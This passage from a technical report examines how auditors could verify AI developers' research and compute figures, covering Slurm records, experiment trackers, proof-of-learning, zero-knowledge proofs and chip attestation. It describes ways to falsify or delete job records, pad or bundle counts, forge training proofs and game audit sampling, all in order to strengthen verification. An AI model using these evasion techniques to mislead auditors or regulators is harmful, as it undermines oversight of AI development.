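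Two people can also get different counts from the same database. According to SchedMD's *sacct*, the command by default shows only the current day's jobs on the local cluster, and ordinary users see only their own. It also hides all but the latest record for each job number. If Slurm requeued the two crashed runs in the example under their old numbers, the default list for the sweep would show 72 jobs instead of 74. The auditor should therefore specify an exact query that covers all users, all clusters and duplicate records, and run it with enough privileges to see them all.

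### Who can change the records

Slurm's accounting exists to help administrators share a cluster and set limits, and it gives them considerable power over old records.

| Who | What they can change after a job ends |
| --- | --- |
| The job's owner | Comments, attached metadata, and an exit code that reflects the owner's judgement of whether the job succeeded |
| A Slurm operator | Attached metadata, and the end times of jobs that Slurm has lost track of |
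| A Slurm administrator | Administrative comments and, according to one part of the manual, the amount of resources a job used |
| Anyone with the database's main login | Any record |

Being able to change a job's recorded resources matters most for GPU-hours. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for the command that edits accounting data, describes an option that sets the resources of finished jobs, with a warning that the original value "will be lost afterwards". But a later line in the manual lists the only fields that anyone can modify after a job ends, and resources are not among them. An auditor could check whether the option works by trying it on a test job in the developer's version of Slurm.

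An honest repair can also distort the totals. Sometimes a job remains open in the database after the controller no longer has a record of it. The repair command sets the job's end time to the latest of its submission, eligibility and start times, and by default marks it as completed. A job that ran for ten hours on eight GPUs would then normally have a recorded length of zero, and its 80 GPU-hours would disappear from the totals.

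The database login is the most serious weakness. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* tells administrators to give SlurmDBD's database user full rights over the accounting tables, and the password is in a configuration file. Anyone who has it can edit or delete job records directly in the database, without using Slurm's commands. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* describes a setting that logs the address, user and type of every request to SlurmDBD, which would help an auditor find changes made through Slurm but not those made directly in the database.

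Developers can also lose records without intending to deceive. Slurm keeps job records forever by default, but administrators can set it to purge those older than, say, 12 months, which deletes them permanently unless archiving is also on. In SchedMD's *not enough job data stored in slurm database* (2023), a user reported that a database held too little job data, and the support engineer asked for the configuration file to check whether a purge was on. If the database service, SlurmDBD, is unavailable for too long, the controller's queue of waiting records fills up and the controller starts dropping records. A setting called "nojobs" stops Slurm from storing any job records.

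Purging individual jobs doesn't immediately remove the aggregated usage totals, which have their own purge setting. An auditor can therefore compare the total GPU-hours with the sum over the remaining jobs. If the total is much higher, records are missing. This comparison won't catch someone who changed both the totals and the job records.

An administrator can load archive files back into the database, and could in principle edit one first. Adding each job record's hash to the tamper-evident log when the job ends would expose such edits, as well as any made with the database password.

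### Gaps in the job numbers

Slurm normally numbers jobs in order, so an auditor can use gaps in the numbers to look for deleted experiments. If a list jumps from 812,000 to 817,000, about 5,000 records are missing from it. Someone may have deleted them deliberately, but a purge, a long database outage or a reset of the counter could also explain the gap. The list may also leave out some jobs because the default query omits those that never became eligible to run, such as a job that a researcher submitted on hold and then cancelled.

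Even the order of the numbers is unreliable, and the counter restarts after reaching its maximum. Josepsson (2017), in *JobId issue after MaxJobId has been reached*, reported that numbering on a cluster with a limit of 67,108,863 began to roll over again every few days. In *New (and recurring) Jobid reuse behavior*, rl303f (2018) described a cluster whose numbering had already restarted from 1 and reached the 900,000s. Whenever Slurm restarted, new jobs on that cluster took unused numbers above 60 million. An auditor comparing job numbers with submission dates there would have found many records out of order, even though nobody had tampered with them.

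Administrators can also reset the job counter. SchedMD's *Purge queue after shutdown* (2016) describes one who did so by accident while clearing a queue, and support staff pointed him to a setting for the first job number. In SchedMD's *Reset jobid* (2017), a support engineer found that deleting the controller's saved state resets the numbers. Both cases were routine maintenance, but a developer could use the same controls to hide jobs.

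An unbroken sequence of job numbers doesn't prove that the list is complete, since other clusters number their jobs separately. A missing number is a good reason to ask for the controller's logs, maintenance records and archives from the date of the gap. The SLUID is safer than the job number for matching records, since SchedMD describes it as unique across the accounting system.

### Experiment trackers

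Researchers often keep a separate record in an experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases. A tracker is closer to what most people mean by an experiment log. The training program sends it the learning rate and other settings, then the loss as training proceeds, and perhaps the finished model. The researcher can compare the 12 runs in the example on one chart, which Slurm's records don't allow.

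The researcher's code determines what the tracker receives. A program that never calls the tracker leaves no entry, and Weights & Biases has a setting that turns off its logging without any other change to the code. The code also determines where one run ends and the next begins. A researcher could log the sweep as 12 runs, as one run with 12 curves, or as one parent run with 12 child runs.

Users can also delete runs. In MLflow, deletion first hides a run, and an administrator can later remove it permanently. People delete runs for ordinary reasons, such as clearing out failed tests, so a tracker can contain far fewer runs than the researcher started. In Weights & Biases, users can also change a run's settings and summary results after it ends.

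| Question | Slurm | Experiment tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What creates the entry? | The scheduler, for every job if accounting is on | The researcher's code |
| What does it describe? | Machines and time | Settings, measurements and sometimes the model |
| What is the unit? | A job or step | Whatever the code calls a run |
| Who can remove an entry? | Administrators | Researchers and administrators |

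The two records are more useful together. Slurm gives each job's number to the programs inside it, so the training code can save that number in the tracker. An auditor can then look for tracker runs without a matching job, and for jobs that used many GPU-hours but left nothing in the tracker. Slurm can also store the tracker's identifier in a job's metadata, but the job's owner can replace that metadata after the job ends. The start entry in a tamper-evident log is therefore a better place for the identifier.

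### Failed, cancelled and very short jobs

Published records from two AI clusters show that a count of jobs depends heavily on which outcomes it includes. In 2019 Microsoft researchers published an analysis of 96,260 jobs over 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, a cluster that the company's teams shared for training neural networks.

| Outcome on Philly | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
| --- | --- | --- |
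| Passed | 69.3% | 44.5% |
| Killed by the user | 13.5% | 37.7% |
| Unsuccessful | 17.2% | 17.8% |

Excluding the killed and unsuccessful jobs would have cut the job count by about 31% and the GPU time by about 55%. Many of the killed jobs probably gave researchers useful information, because seeing that a model isn't improving is a good reason to stop a job. Counting only completed jobs would therefore omit some real experiments. Philly also retried failing jobs automatically, so there were more attempts than jobs.

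The Shanghai AI Laboratory's trace, published at the NSDI conference in 2024, describes two clusters with about 4,700 GPUs that the laboratory used to develop language models. It covers six months of 2023 and about a million jobs. About 40% of the jobs failed and about 7% were cancelled, but the cancelled jobs used more than 60% of the GPU time. Completed jobs used 20% to 30% of it.

Half of the laboratory's GPU jobs lasted about two minutes or less. On one cluster, evaluations made up about 93% of the jobs but used less than 1% of the compute, while pre-training made up about 3% of the jobs and used 94%. A developer with similar records could multiply its job count by more than ten by counting evaluations.

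Both traces are old for AI research, and neither shows the effect of AI agents launching many experiments. Agents can start small jobs at any hour and retry them without waiting for a person, so the share of very short jobs may now be higher. They can also run many programs inside one allocation, which would reduce the number of jobs.

### Splitting, padding and bundling

A developer can increase its job count without writing a false entry by splitting one piece of work into several jobs. In the example, the researcher could save the model every hour and submit each ten-hour run as ten one-hour jobs. The 12 successful runs would then produce 120 training jobs but use almost the same number of GPU-hours. Splitting is also normal practice because clusters often limit how long a job may last. A month-long training run on a cluster with a one-day limit needs at least 30 jobs.

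Padding means adding real but trivial jobs. A script could train a tiny model for one minute, change the seed and repeat this thousands of times. All the jobs would appear in Slurm, the tracker and the tamper-evident log, and the auditor could confirm that each one ran. The auditor would still have to judge whether they were research. A developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that some of them were tests of its software.

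Bundling many runs into one job lowers the count. Slurm stores a separate record for each program a job's script launches as a step, but not for programs it starts directly. An agent could hold eight GPUs for a week, start 12 training runs and 60 evaluations from its own command line, and leave one job record with no steps for the individual runs. Researchers also bundle work for good reasons, since each new job may have to wait in a queue. A company that switches from separate jobs to long agent sessions could therefore report fewer experiments while doing more research.

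A long session also raises GPU-hours because they include idle time. If the agent holds eight GPUs while it spends two hours reading results and writing code, Slurm adds 16 GPU-hours.

### Testing possible counting rules

The most direct remedy is a fixed counting rule, published before the quarter begins. It could define an experiment as one run with a distinct combination of code, data, settings and seed. Restarts would count as part of the original run, and evaluations as part of the run they test. The sweep would then count as 12 experiments, whether the researcher submits 12 jobs, splits them into 120 or puts everything in one allocation.

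To apply the rule, the auditor needs a log entry for each run, because Slurm doesn't record which jobs belong together. The hashes in the start entries let the auditor group restarts automatically, but a developer can make a repeated run look new by adding a blank line to the code. The rule also doesn't stop a developer from padding the count with runs that differ only in their seeds. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the runs and decide whether such differences are meaningful.

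Counting hypotheses instead of runs would remove most repetition from the count, but the count would depend more on how researchers word their hypotheses. One person could write "find the best learning rate", while another writes a separate hypothesis for each of four rates. The auditor could require researchers to register hypotheses in advance, but that wouldn't make these two people count the same way.

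A minimum size is an easy way to exclude trivial jobs. In the example, a threshold of one GPU-hour removes the 60 evaluations and keeps the 14 training attempts. A threshold of 50 GPU-hours also removes the two crashed attempts, leaving 12. However, the cutoff is arbitrary and can exclude valuable work, such as a careful study of a model's inner workings run on a single GPU. It also gives developers a reason to bundle small jobs until they pass the threshold.

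Weighting by GPU-hours largely removes the effect of splitting and bundling, because the same work uses roughly the same compute however the developer divides it. It also makes padding more expensive. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 experiments of 80 GPU-hours each, AI systems direct 30% of them, and the developer wants to report 50%. If it reports a plain count, it needs 400 extra AI-directed experiments of any size. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, reaching 50% costs far more when experiments are weighted by GPU-hours.

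| Published figure | Least padding needed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all jobs | 400 jobs of one GPU-minute | About $13 |
| Share of jobs of at least 10 GPU-hours | 400 jobs of 10 GPU-hours | $8,000 |
| Share of GPU-hours | 32,000 GPU-hours | $64,000 |

Even $64,000 is little money for a large developer. But the padding for the last row equals 40% of the compute that the real experiments used, and this proportion stays the same as the research budget grows. A developer that uses $1 billion of research compute in a quarter would have to spend another $400 million on padding, and it might not have enough chips.

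When research activity is measured in GPU-hours, one very large run can hide everything else. If a developer runs 12,000 experiments of 80 GPU-hours and one pre-training run of 28 million GPU-hours, the pre-training run accounts for about 97% of the total. The share directed by AI would then depend almost entirely on how the developer classified that one run. Faster chips also do the same work in fewer GPU-hours, so a developer that replaces its hardware could appear to do less research. Pre-training should therefore have its own line, and a comparison between quarters should include the types of chip used.

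The developer could also publish the whole distribution of job sizes. For the sweep, it would look like this:

| Size of job | Jobs | Total GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 GPU-hour | 60 | 30 |
| 1 to 50 GPU-hours | 2 | 80 |
| Over 50 GPU-hours | 12 | 960 |

Such a table lets readers choose their own threshold and makes splitting and padding easier to see. If the researcher split each successful run into ten jobs, the last row would be empty and the middle row would contain 122 jobs, while the total would still be 1,070 GPU-hours. A sudden increase in tiny jobs would stand out against the previous quarter. But a distribution doesn't show why it changed, and a move from separate jobs to agent sessions could look much like deliberate bundling.

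Such a table would be commercially sensitive, like the compute split. For such metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop confidential reporting systems and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. A job-size table could go through the same systems or only to the auditor, and the public could see a version with broader size bands.

The fixed rule and the distribution work best together. The rule gives a headline number that everyone calculates the same way, and the distribution shows the auditor how much of that number comes from small runs. The developer should also set up its agents to launch each run as a separate Slurm step, so that a long session leaves one record per run. The auditor could then compare the number of steps with the start entries in the tamper-evident log.

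## Whether a recorded run took place as described

A tamper-evident log can reveal that an entry was changed after it was written, but not that the entry was false to begin with. Suppose a developer has logged the three learning-rate runs described earlier and wants a fourth result without paying for the run. An employee writes a start entry with a learning rate of 0.002, waits a few hours, and writes an end entry with a loss of 2.52. The loss is believable because the real runs at 0.001 and 0.003 ended at 2.41 and 2.63. The log still passes every integrity check even though the fourth run never took place.

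Three methods can provide evidence that a recorded run took place as described. An independent platform can monitor the run and sign a record of it, an auditor can repeat part of the run, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that the computation is correct. Each method provides stronger evidence than the one before it but currently works for a narrower range of programs.

### Signed provenance

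A model's provenance is the record of the data, code, settings and machines that produced it. Companies usually write this record themselves, often as a "model card", a page of notes that they can edit at will.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) describes a prototype platform that both trains a model and writes the record of its training. The user uploads a dataset, a model to train and settings such as the batch size. The platform trains the model in an isolated software container and records the container's version and resource use. It then computes SHA-256 hashes of the inputs, the trained model, the performance measurements and the logs, lists the hashes in a file, and signs the file with its own key. It also signs a summary called an AI bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can then make four checks.

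| Check | What a match shows |
| --- | --- |
| Signature on the bill of materials | The platform's key signed it, and nobody has edited it since |
| Signature on the list of hashes | The platform's key signed this account of the training steps |
| Hash of one file that the outsider holds | This is the file that the run used or produced |
| Hashes of all files in the platform's storage | Nobody has replaced a stored file |

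If such a record backed a log entry, the employee in the example could not simply type in a fourth run. To fake one, the developer would need the platform's signing key or a way to make the platform sign a record of training that never happened.

This protection disappears if the developer owns the platform, because the developer can then sign a record of a run that never happened. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving what an AI model computed, rejects signed receipts because the suspected party writes them. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore want a neutral third party to run the platform, and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it.

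Even if the operator is independent, users who can run their own code on the platform's machines could skip the recording step or forge its output. The prototype therefore accepts no custom code, only a few approved workflows that sort or predict values from tables and images. That rule would exclude most research at an AI company, where experiments often test a change to the code. The tests were also small, with the longest training run taking less than four minutes on one consumer graphics card. Writing the record added about 0.4 seconds. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept and acknowledge that a stolen key or an escape from the container would defeat it.

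*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) specifies what the record should contain without changing the training code. It lists six kinds of claim, each of which an auditor of research figures could test.

| Claim | Contents | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Names, versions or hashes of the datasets, and how the run sampled them | Ask for a dataset that matches the hash |
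| Code | Training scripts, configuration and version | Read the code and run it |
| Software | Library versions and the hash of the container | Rebuild the same environment |
| Settings | Hash of the learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, among others | Ask for the values and hash them |
| Hardware | Hash of the chip type and driver versions | Compare with the machines in the scheduler record |
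| Run | Start and end times, and hashes of the logs and outputs | Compare the times with the scheduler record, and ask for the outputs |

The record carries a signature made with Sigstore, an open-source signing service, and is tied to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different model. It is intended for companies that want to check models before letting them into their systems. A company's checkpoint would admit a model, block it, or quarantine it when the evidence is insufficient. Tan and colleagues have published a plan for evaluating the idea but no results. They don't require an independent party to observe the training, so a valid signature may identify only the person who made the claims.

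The quarantine rule would suit an audit of research figures. An auditor could report that a developer logged 12,000 runs, of which 9,000 have an independently signed record, instead of accepting or rejecting all 12,000.

Even if nobody independent watched the run, the six claims make a false entry harder to write, because the employee needs a dataset, code and a trained model that fit together. But the employee could take all three from the real run, which used a learning rate of 0.003, and change only the learning rate in the settings to 0.002. Every hash would match its file. To discover the lie, someone would have to train with a learning rate of 0.002 and see that a different model comes out.

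### Repeating the work

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way to check whether a recorded training run took place as described, to settle disputes about who had trained a model. A thief may have a copy of the finished model but normally lacks its training history, so the true owner can prove ownership by showing that history.

The trainer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, such as every few hundred steps. It also records the settings, the order of the training data and a hash of the data. To check a segment of the run, a verifier loads one checkpoint and repeats the steps up to the next with the same data. The segment passes if the result is within a set tolerance of the checkpoint that the trainer saved. Jia and colleagues recommended checking the segments in which the model changed most, since a forger who skips the training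 must have a large jump between some pair of checkpoints. They argued that forging a full history would take at least as much work as training the model.

Rui Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that forging a proof could take less computation. A forger could adjust the training data slightly until a step produced the desired checkpoint, much as attackers alter an image to fool a classifier. Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, then found that changing the verifier's settings would stop these attacks, but they devised others that needed less computation and worked across settings. They concluded that nobody could make proof-of-learning provably robust without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

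In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check which data a model had trained on. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance, and the seed fixes the order of the data, so a forger can't pick an order that suits the forgery. A model also temporarily fits data it has just seen unusually well, so a verifier can test each checkpoint for this effect on the data that supposedly came just before it. In experiments on small language models, their checks caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning, but small amounts of undisclosed data could still go undetected.

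For a research log, the checkpoints must be fixed before the auditor chooses what to repeat. Otherwise the developer could wait for the auditor's list and run only those experiments. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a rule that would cover this. Developers would have to commit every checkpoint, along with the training data used between checkpoints, to at least one independent body. The commitments would be hashes or something similar, so the body wouldn't see the models. A log with outside digests could serve the same purpose if each end entry contained the hashes of the run's checkpoints.

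### Why identical runs end with different weights

An auditor who repeats an honest run will often get a slightly different model, even with the same code, data, settings and seed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1.

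An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on which of its threads finishes first. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) identifies three places where this happens: the standard library for multiplying matrices, the software that combines results from several chips, and the code for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to one another. Every training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so these small differences can grow over thousands of steps. A different type of chip usually adds further differences.

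The hash of the repeated model will therefore not match the hash in the log. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether the two models are nearly identical or completely different, so the developer has to keep the checkpoint itself, and the auditor has to measure the distance between the two models and decide how much is acceptable.

A forger can exploit the auditor's tolerance for small differences. Suppose honest repetitions of a segment differ by up to 0.05 in distance, and the auditor accepts anything below that. A forger with a finished model 40 units away from a random starting point places 1,000 false checkpoints on a straight line between the two, 0.04 apart, and records a learning rate close to zero. When the auditor repeats a segment, the model barely moves and ends about 0.04 from the next checkpoint, so the segment passes. One of Fang and colleagues' attacks used tiny updates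 in this way. The auditor can stop this version by requiring each segment to move the model much further than the tolerance.

The tolerance also lets a developer count one run several times. The developer could copy the finished model, add a little random noise to its parameters, and log the copy as a separate run. The copy would have a new hash, and repeating the run would produce a model within the tolerance of both. The counting rule from the previous section would catch this unless the developer also made a trivial change to the code, in which case the entries would look distinct until someone compared the models.

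Comparing only the final loss would be simpler, and it would expose a loss that an employee had changed from 2.63 to 2.13. It wouldn't expose the invented run at 0.002, because anyone can guess a plausible loss. Comparing the parameters would expose that run, since nobody can guess millions of them.

Removing the randomness from training would make a tolerance unnecessary. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that fully repeatable training is possible on eight chips with a model of 7 billion parameters, with a modest loss of speed. This is harder for larger models, because one common way to split a model across chips has no fast repeatable version yet. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh used a different method to get exact repetition across three types of Nvidia chip. Their method calculates with more digits than necessary, rounds at fixed points, and shares the rounding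 decision whenever a number is close to a rounding boundary. They tested it on models with 23 million and 117 million parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

A LessWrong commenter on the MIRI-hosted proposal argues that repeating a run exactly is much harder than supporters imply. Every library, every piece of chip code and the whole data pipeline must be repeatable at once, and any software update can break this without warning. The objection is strongest against a rule that covers every run on a cluster for years, and weaker against an audit that needs only a small sample and allows a tolerance. Even then, the auditor should repeat runs within weeks, while the developer still has the same software and the original data.

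A single failed repetition may be due to a hardware fault rather than a false entry, because chips occasionally give wrong results without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing such faults from cheating as an open problem. The auditor can repeat the segment on other machines. If those repetitions agree with one another but not with the log, and the same happens with several entries, a hardware fault becomes an unlikely explanation.

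### How many runs to repeat

An auditor can't repeat 12,000 experiments, but a random sample is enough to find widespread invention. If a share f of the entries is false, one randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − f. All n chosen entries are true with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the entries are false, an auditor who checks 300 entries at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. When the fraction of false entries, f, is small, the auditor needs about 3/f checks to reach 95%.

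| Share of false entries | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the log. Three hundred checks cover 2.5% of a log with 12,000 entries and 0.25% of one with 120,000.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If the tolerance or missing data lets half of the false entries pass, f is effectively 0.5% instead of 1%, and 300 checks have only a 78% chance of finding at least one.

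It also assumes that the developer can't influence which positions are checked. If the auditor derives the 300 positions from the log digest with a public formula, the developer can compute them before anyone else. If any of these entries is false, the developer can add a harmless correction to the log, get a new digest and try again. With 1% of the entries false, it would need about 20 tries on average. Song's protocol derives its samples from a hash and has to withstand up to 2^64 such attempts, which is one reason it checks 315 samples to catch a computation that is half wrong. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing the positions at random after receiving the digest.

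If the published figure is a share of GPU-hours, the auditor should choose entries in proportion to their GPU-hours. Otherwise a false entry for a huge run is no more likely to be checked than a false entry for a one-minute test. For very long runs, the auditor can choose one segment between two checkpoints and repeat only that segment.

Sampling is very good at catching an inflated share if the developer invented entries to get it. If 400 of 1,400 logged experiments are false, as in the earlier example, ten checks have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. However, sampling the log can't find omitted entries, so it can't expose a developer that reached the same share by leaving out human-directed experiments.

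### Proofs that keep the run secret

To repeat a run, the auditor needs the developer's code, data and model. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because it can convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could prove that they have code, data and settings matching the hashes in the run's start entry, and that running them produces a model matching the hash in its end entry. If this is true, the developer can always produce a valid proof, and if it is false, they have only a negligible chance of doing so.

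Some proofs of computation do not keep a model's weights secret. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves a language model's calculations exactly, but each proof reveals some numbers from the calculation. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a model's secret weights. The system therefore suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

Proof systems save work by testing a calculation at random instead of repeating it. Suppose a chip outputs C as the product of matrices A and B. A checker can pick a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two columns will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product directly takes about a trillion multiplications, and the check takes 300 million. Real systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and also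 hide the numbers from the checker.

This method needs exact arithmetic. On a chip that rounds, the two columns differ slightly even when everyone is honest. Most existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first and prove what that version would compute. This is a serious gap for a claim about a training run, because the whole-number version never ran on the developer's chips.

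Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to close it for the pre-training of large language models:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the data and the initial parameters.
2. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the developer links them in a hash chain. A separate device records the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a consistent set of calculations that never took place.
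3. The auditor signs the end of the chain, and then picks a step, an intermediate result and random positions within it.
4. The developer reloads the stored parameters, repeats that step, and proves that the values at those positions match the Merkle roots and follow from the declared operations, including the chip's rounding.

If 4,605 positions are checked at random, an intermediate result with at least 1% of its values wrong has a probability of at most about 10^-20 of going undetected, by the same sampling formula applied within a single step. The proofs can also include a running total of operations, which would let a regulator enforce a compute threshold such as the 10^26 operations in the Illinois law.

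The system does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to change each parameter, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated this, and that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Their survey mentions earlier proofs of training for image models with tens of millions of parameters, so the claim presumably concerns the rounded arithmetic that chips use. Another open problem is matching network messages with the calculations that produced them.

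The design leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each word and which many developers now prefer. It does not suit ordinary experiments either, because the developer has to describe every operation of a training step in a fixed format. The software that would translate research code into this format is another of the thirteen problems. In the earlier example of 12,000 small experiments and one pre-training run, such a proof might cover the pre-training run, which used 97% of the GPU-hours, but none of the small experiments.

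### What FlashProve proves

Proofs are further along for inference. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A provider publishes a commitment to a model, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal its weights. For each reply, the provider then produces a proof that the committed model gives that reply to that prompt. A customer can check the proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

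Anthropic tested its prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits Anthropic reports. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks its replies by a fixed rule, while commercial services use rounded arithmetic and some randomness.

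Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when researchers compared 192 replies from conventional inference with the whole-number model's preferred words, none matched at every position. Under the strict rule, a developer therefore couldn't normally prove replies it already has on file. A looser rule accepts words that the model ranked lower, but then a valid proof doesn't establish how the text was produced. A proof also covers only the positions that someone chose to check, and Anthropic's main test checked one word or word fragment per reply. The customer also needs to get the model's fingerprint from a trusted source.

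Song tries to prove replies produced by conventional inference by checking a sample of the calculations and allowing for the chip's rounding. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the calculations wrong in every reply and still pass. Song has run full proofs only on small models.

Even a perfect proof that a model produced a reply would establish little about how research was done. If a log entry states that an AI system designed an experiment, the developer could prove that its model wrote the plan, but a researcher could have put the whole plan in the prompt and asked the model to repeat it. The proof also wouldn't show that anyone carried out the plan. An AI agent that runs experiments reads and writes far more than 1,024 tokens, so the prototype couldn't cover its work in a single proof.

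PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that such proofs could help to verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) mentions auditors who want to confirm that a company has devoted a certain amount of compute to a promised purpose. Proofs could give such an auditor a minimum but not a maximum, because the developer can also run inference without proving it. If a developer proves a million different replies, someone performed at least that much inference. Song points out that any proof of this kind shows that the provider has a correct record of the calculation, but doesn't identify the chip that performed it.

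### Real runs without a purpose

None of the three methods detects padding, the real but trivial jobs described in the previous section, because those jobs take place as recorded. An independent platform would sign a record of every one-minute run. An auditor who repeated such a run would get the same result. Repeating it would also be much easier than repeating a frontier experiment, because it is short and needs one chip. Proofs of training would probably become practical for such runs first, since training is easiest to prove for small models.

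## What a chip can certify about its own use

A mathematical proof can show that somebody performed a calculation correctly, but not which chip did it. A signature made with a key inside the chip ties a statement to that physical device. The signed statement is called an attestation, and remote attestation lets an auditor check it from a distance. The most useful attestation for an audit of research figures would be a signed total of the work a chip has done. NVIDIA's data-centre chips can sign evidence of their identity and firmware state, but not such a total.

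### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a server in the developer's data centre contains a genuine NVIDIA chip with unmodified firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip.

1. At the factory, the chip gets a key pair. The secret key stays inside the chip.
2. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a chip it built.
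3. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip collects measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
6. The auditor checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and then compares the measurements with reference values that the maker publishes for each firmware version.

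The nonce prevents the developer from reusing an old report. Without it, the developer could save a report in January, install modified firmware in February, and send the January report whenever the auditor asked.

In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes how measurement requests work on Hopper, an NVIDIA chip generation. The request passes through the driver, the software that lets a server use its chips, to a small processor on the chip, which returns the signed measurements. The driver runs on the developer's own server and could block the request, but it couldn't alter the report without invalidating the signature.

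A failed check also needs a consequence. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier just files the results where nobody looks. In an audit, the consequence could be leaving the failed chip's compute out of the published figure.

### The hash chain in a Trusted Platform Module

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that is separate from the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, maintains its specification. The module has registers that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only submit a measurement, and the module then replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement:

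new value = H(old value, measurement).

The register holds zero when the server starts. Each program then measures the next one before launching it.

| Step | Who submits the measurement | Register value afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Startup code measures the firmware | P1 = H(0, hash of the firmware) |
| 2 | Firmware measures the boot loader, which loads the operating system | P2 = H(P1, hash of the boot loader) |
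| 3 | Boot loader measures the core of the operating system | P3 = H(P2, hash of the core) |

A modified boot loader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware submitted that measurement before the boot loader ran. The server keeps an ordinary list of the measurements. The module signs P3 together with the auditor's nonce, and the auditor recomputes the chain from the list and checks that it ends in P3.

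This is the same structure as the chain of three learning-rate runs, but the developer can't rebuild it because the module has no command for replacing a register's value. The module therefore serves the same purpose as an outside copy of an experiment log's last hash.

But restarting the server resets the register to zero, so the signed value covers only the software loaded since the last start. A developer could run modified software for three weeks, restart with the approved version, and pass the check. Current modules include a count of restarts in their signed reports, which would show the auditor that the server had restarted.

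A module can also store counters that only rise and that survive a restart. Such a counter could not reliably record a chip's working hours, because the module would add an hour only when software on the server sent a command, and the developer controls that software. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note more generally that a secure module can process false input correctly and still produce a worthless result.

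### Identity, software and work

It is easy to read too much into a successful attestation, because three different statements can sound alike.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | Available from NVIDIA's chips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This is a genuine chip | The maker's certificate and a signature over the nonce | Yes |
| This software is loaded on it | Measurements that match reference values | Yes for firmware and driver |
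| This chip did so much work | A signed counter that nobody can reset | No |

A chip can pass the first two tests whether it has sat idle since delivery or run continuously for a year.

The second statement usually covers the maker's software, not the researcher's. To also cover the researcher's program, the developer would have to run it in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that this technology already lets outsiders check which code is running in the isolated area. It describes the existing tools as a patchwork that lacks the precise standards a regulation or agreement would need.

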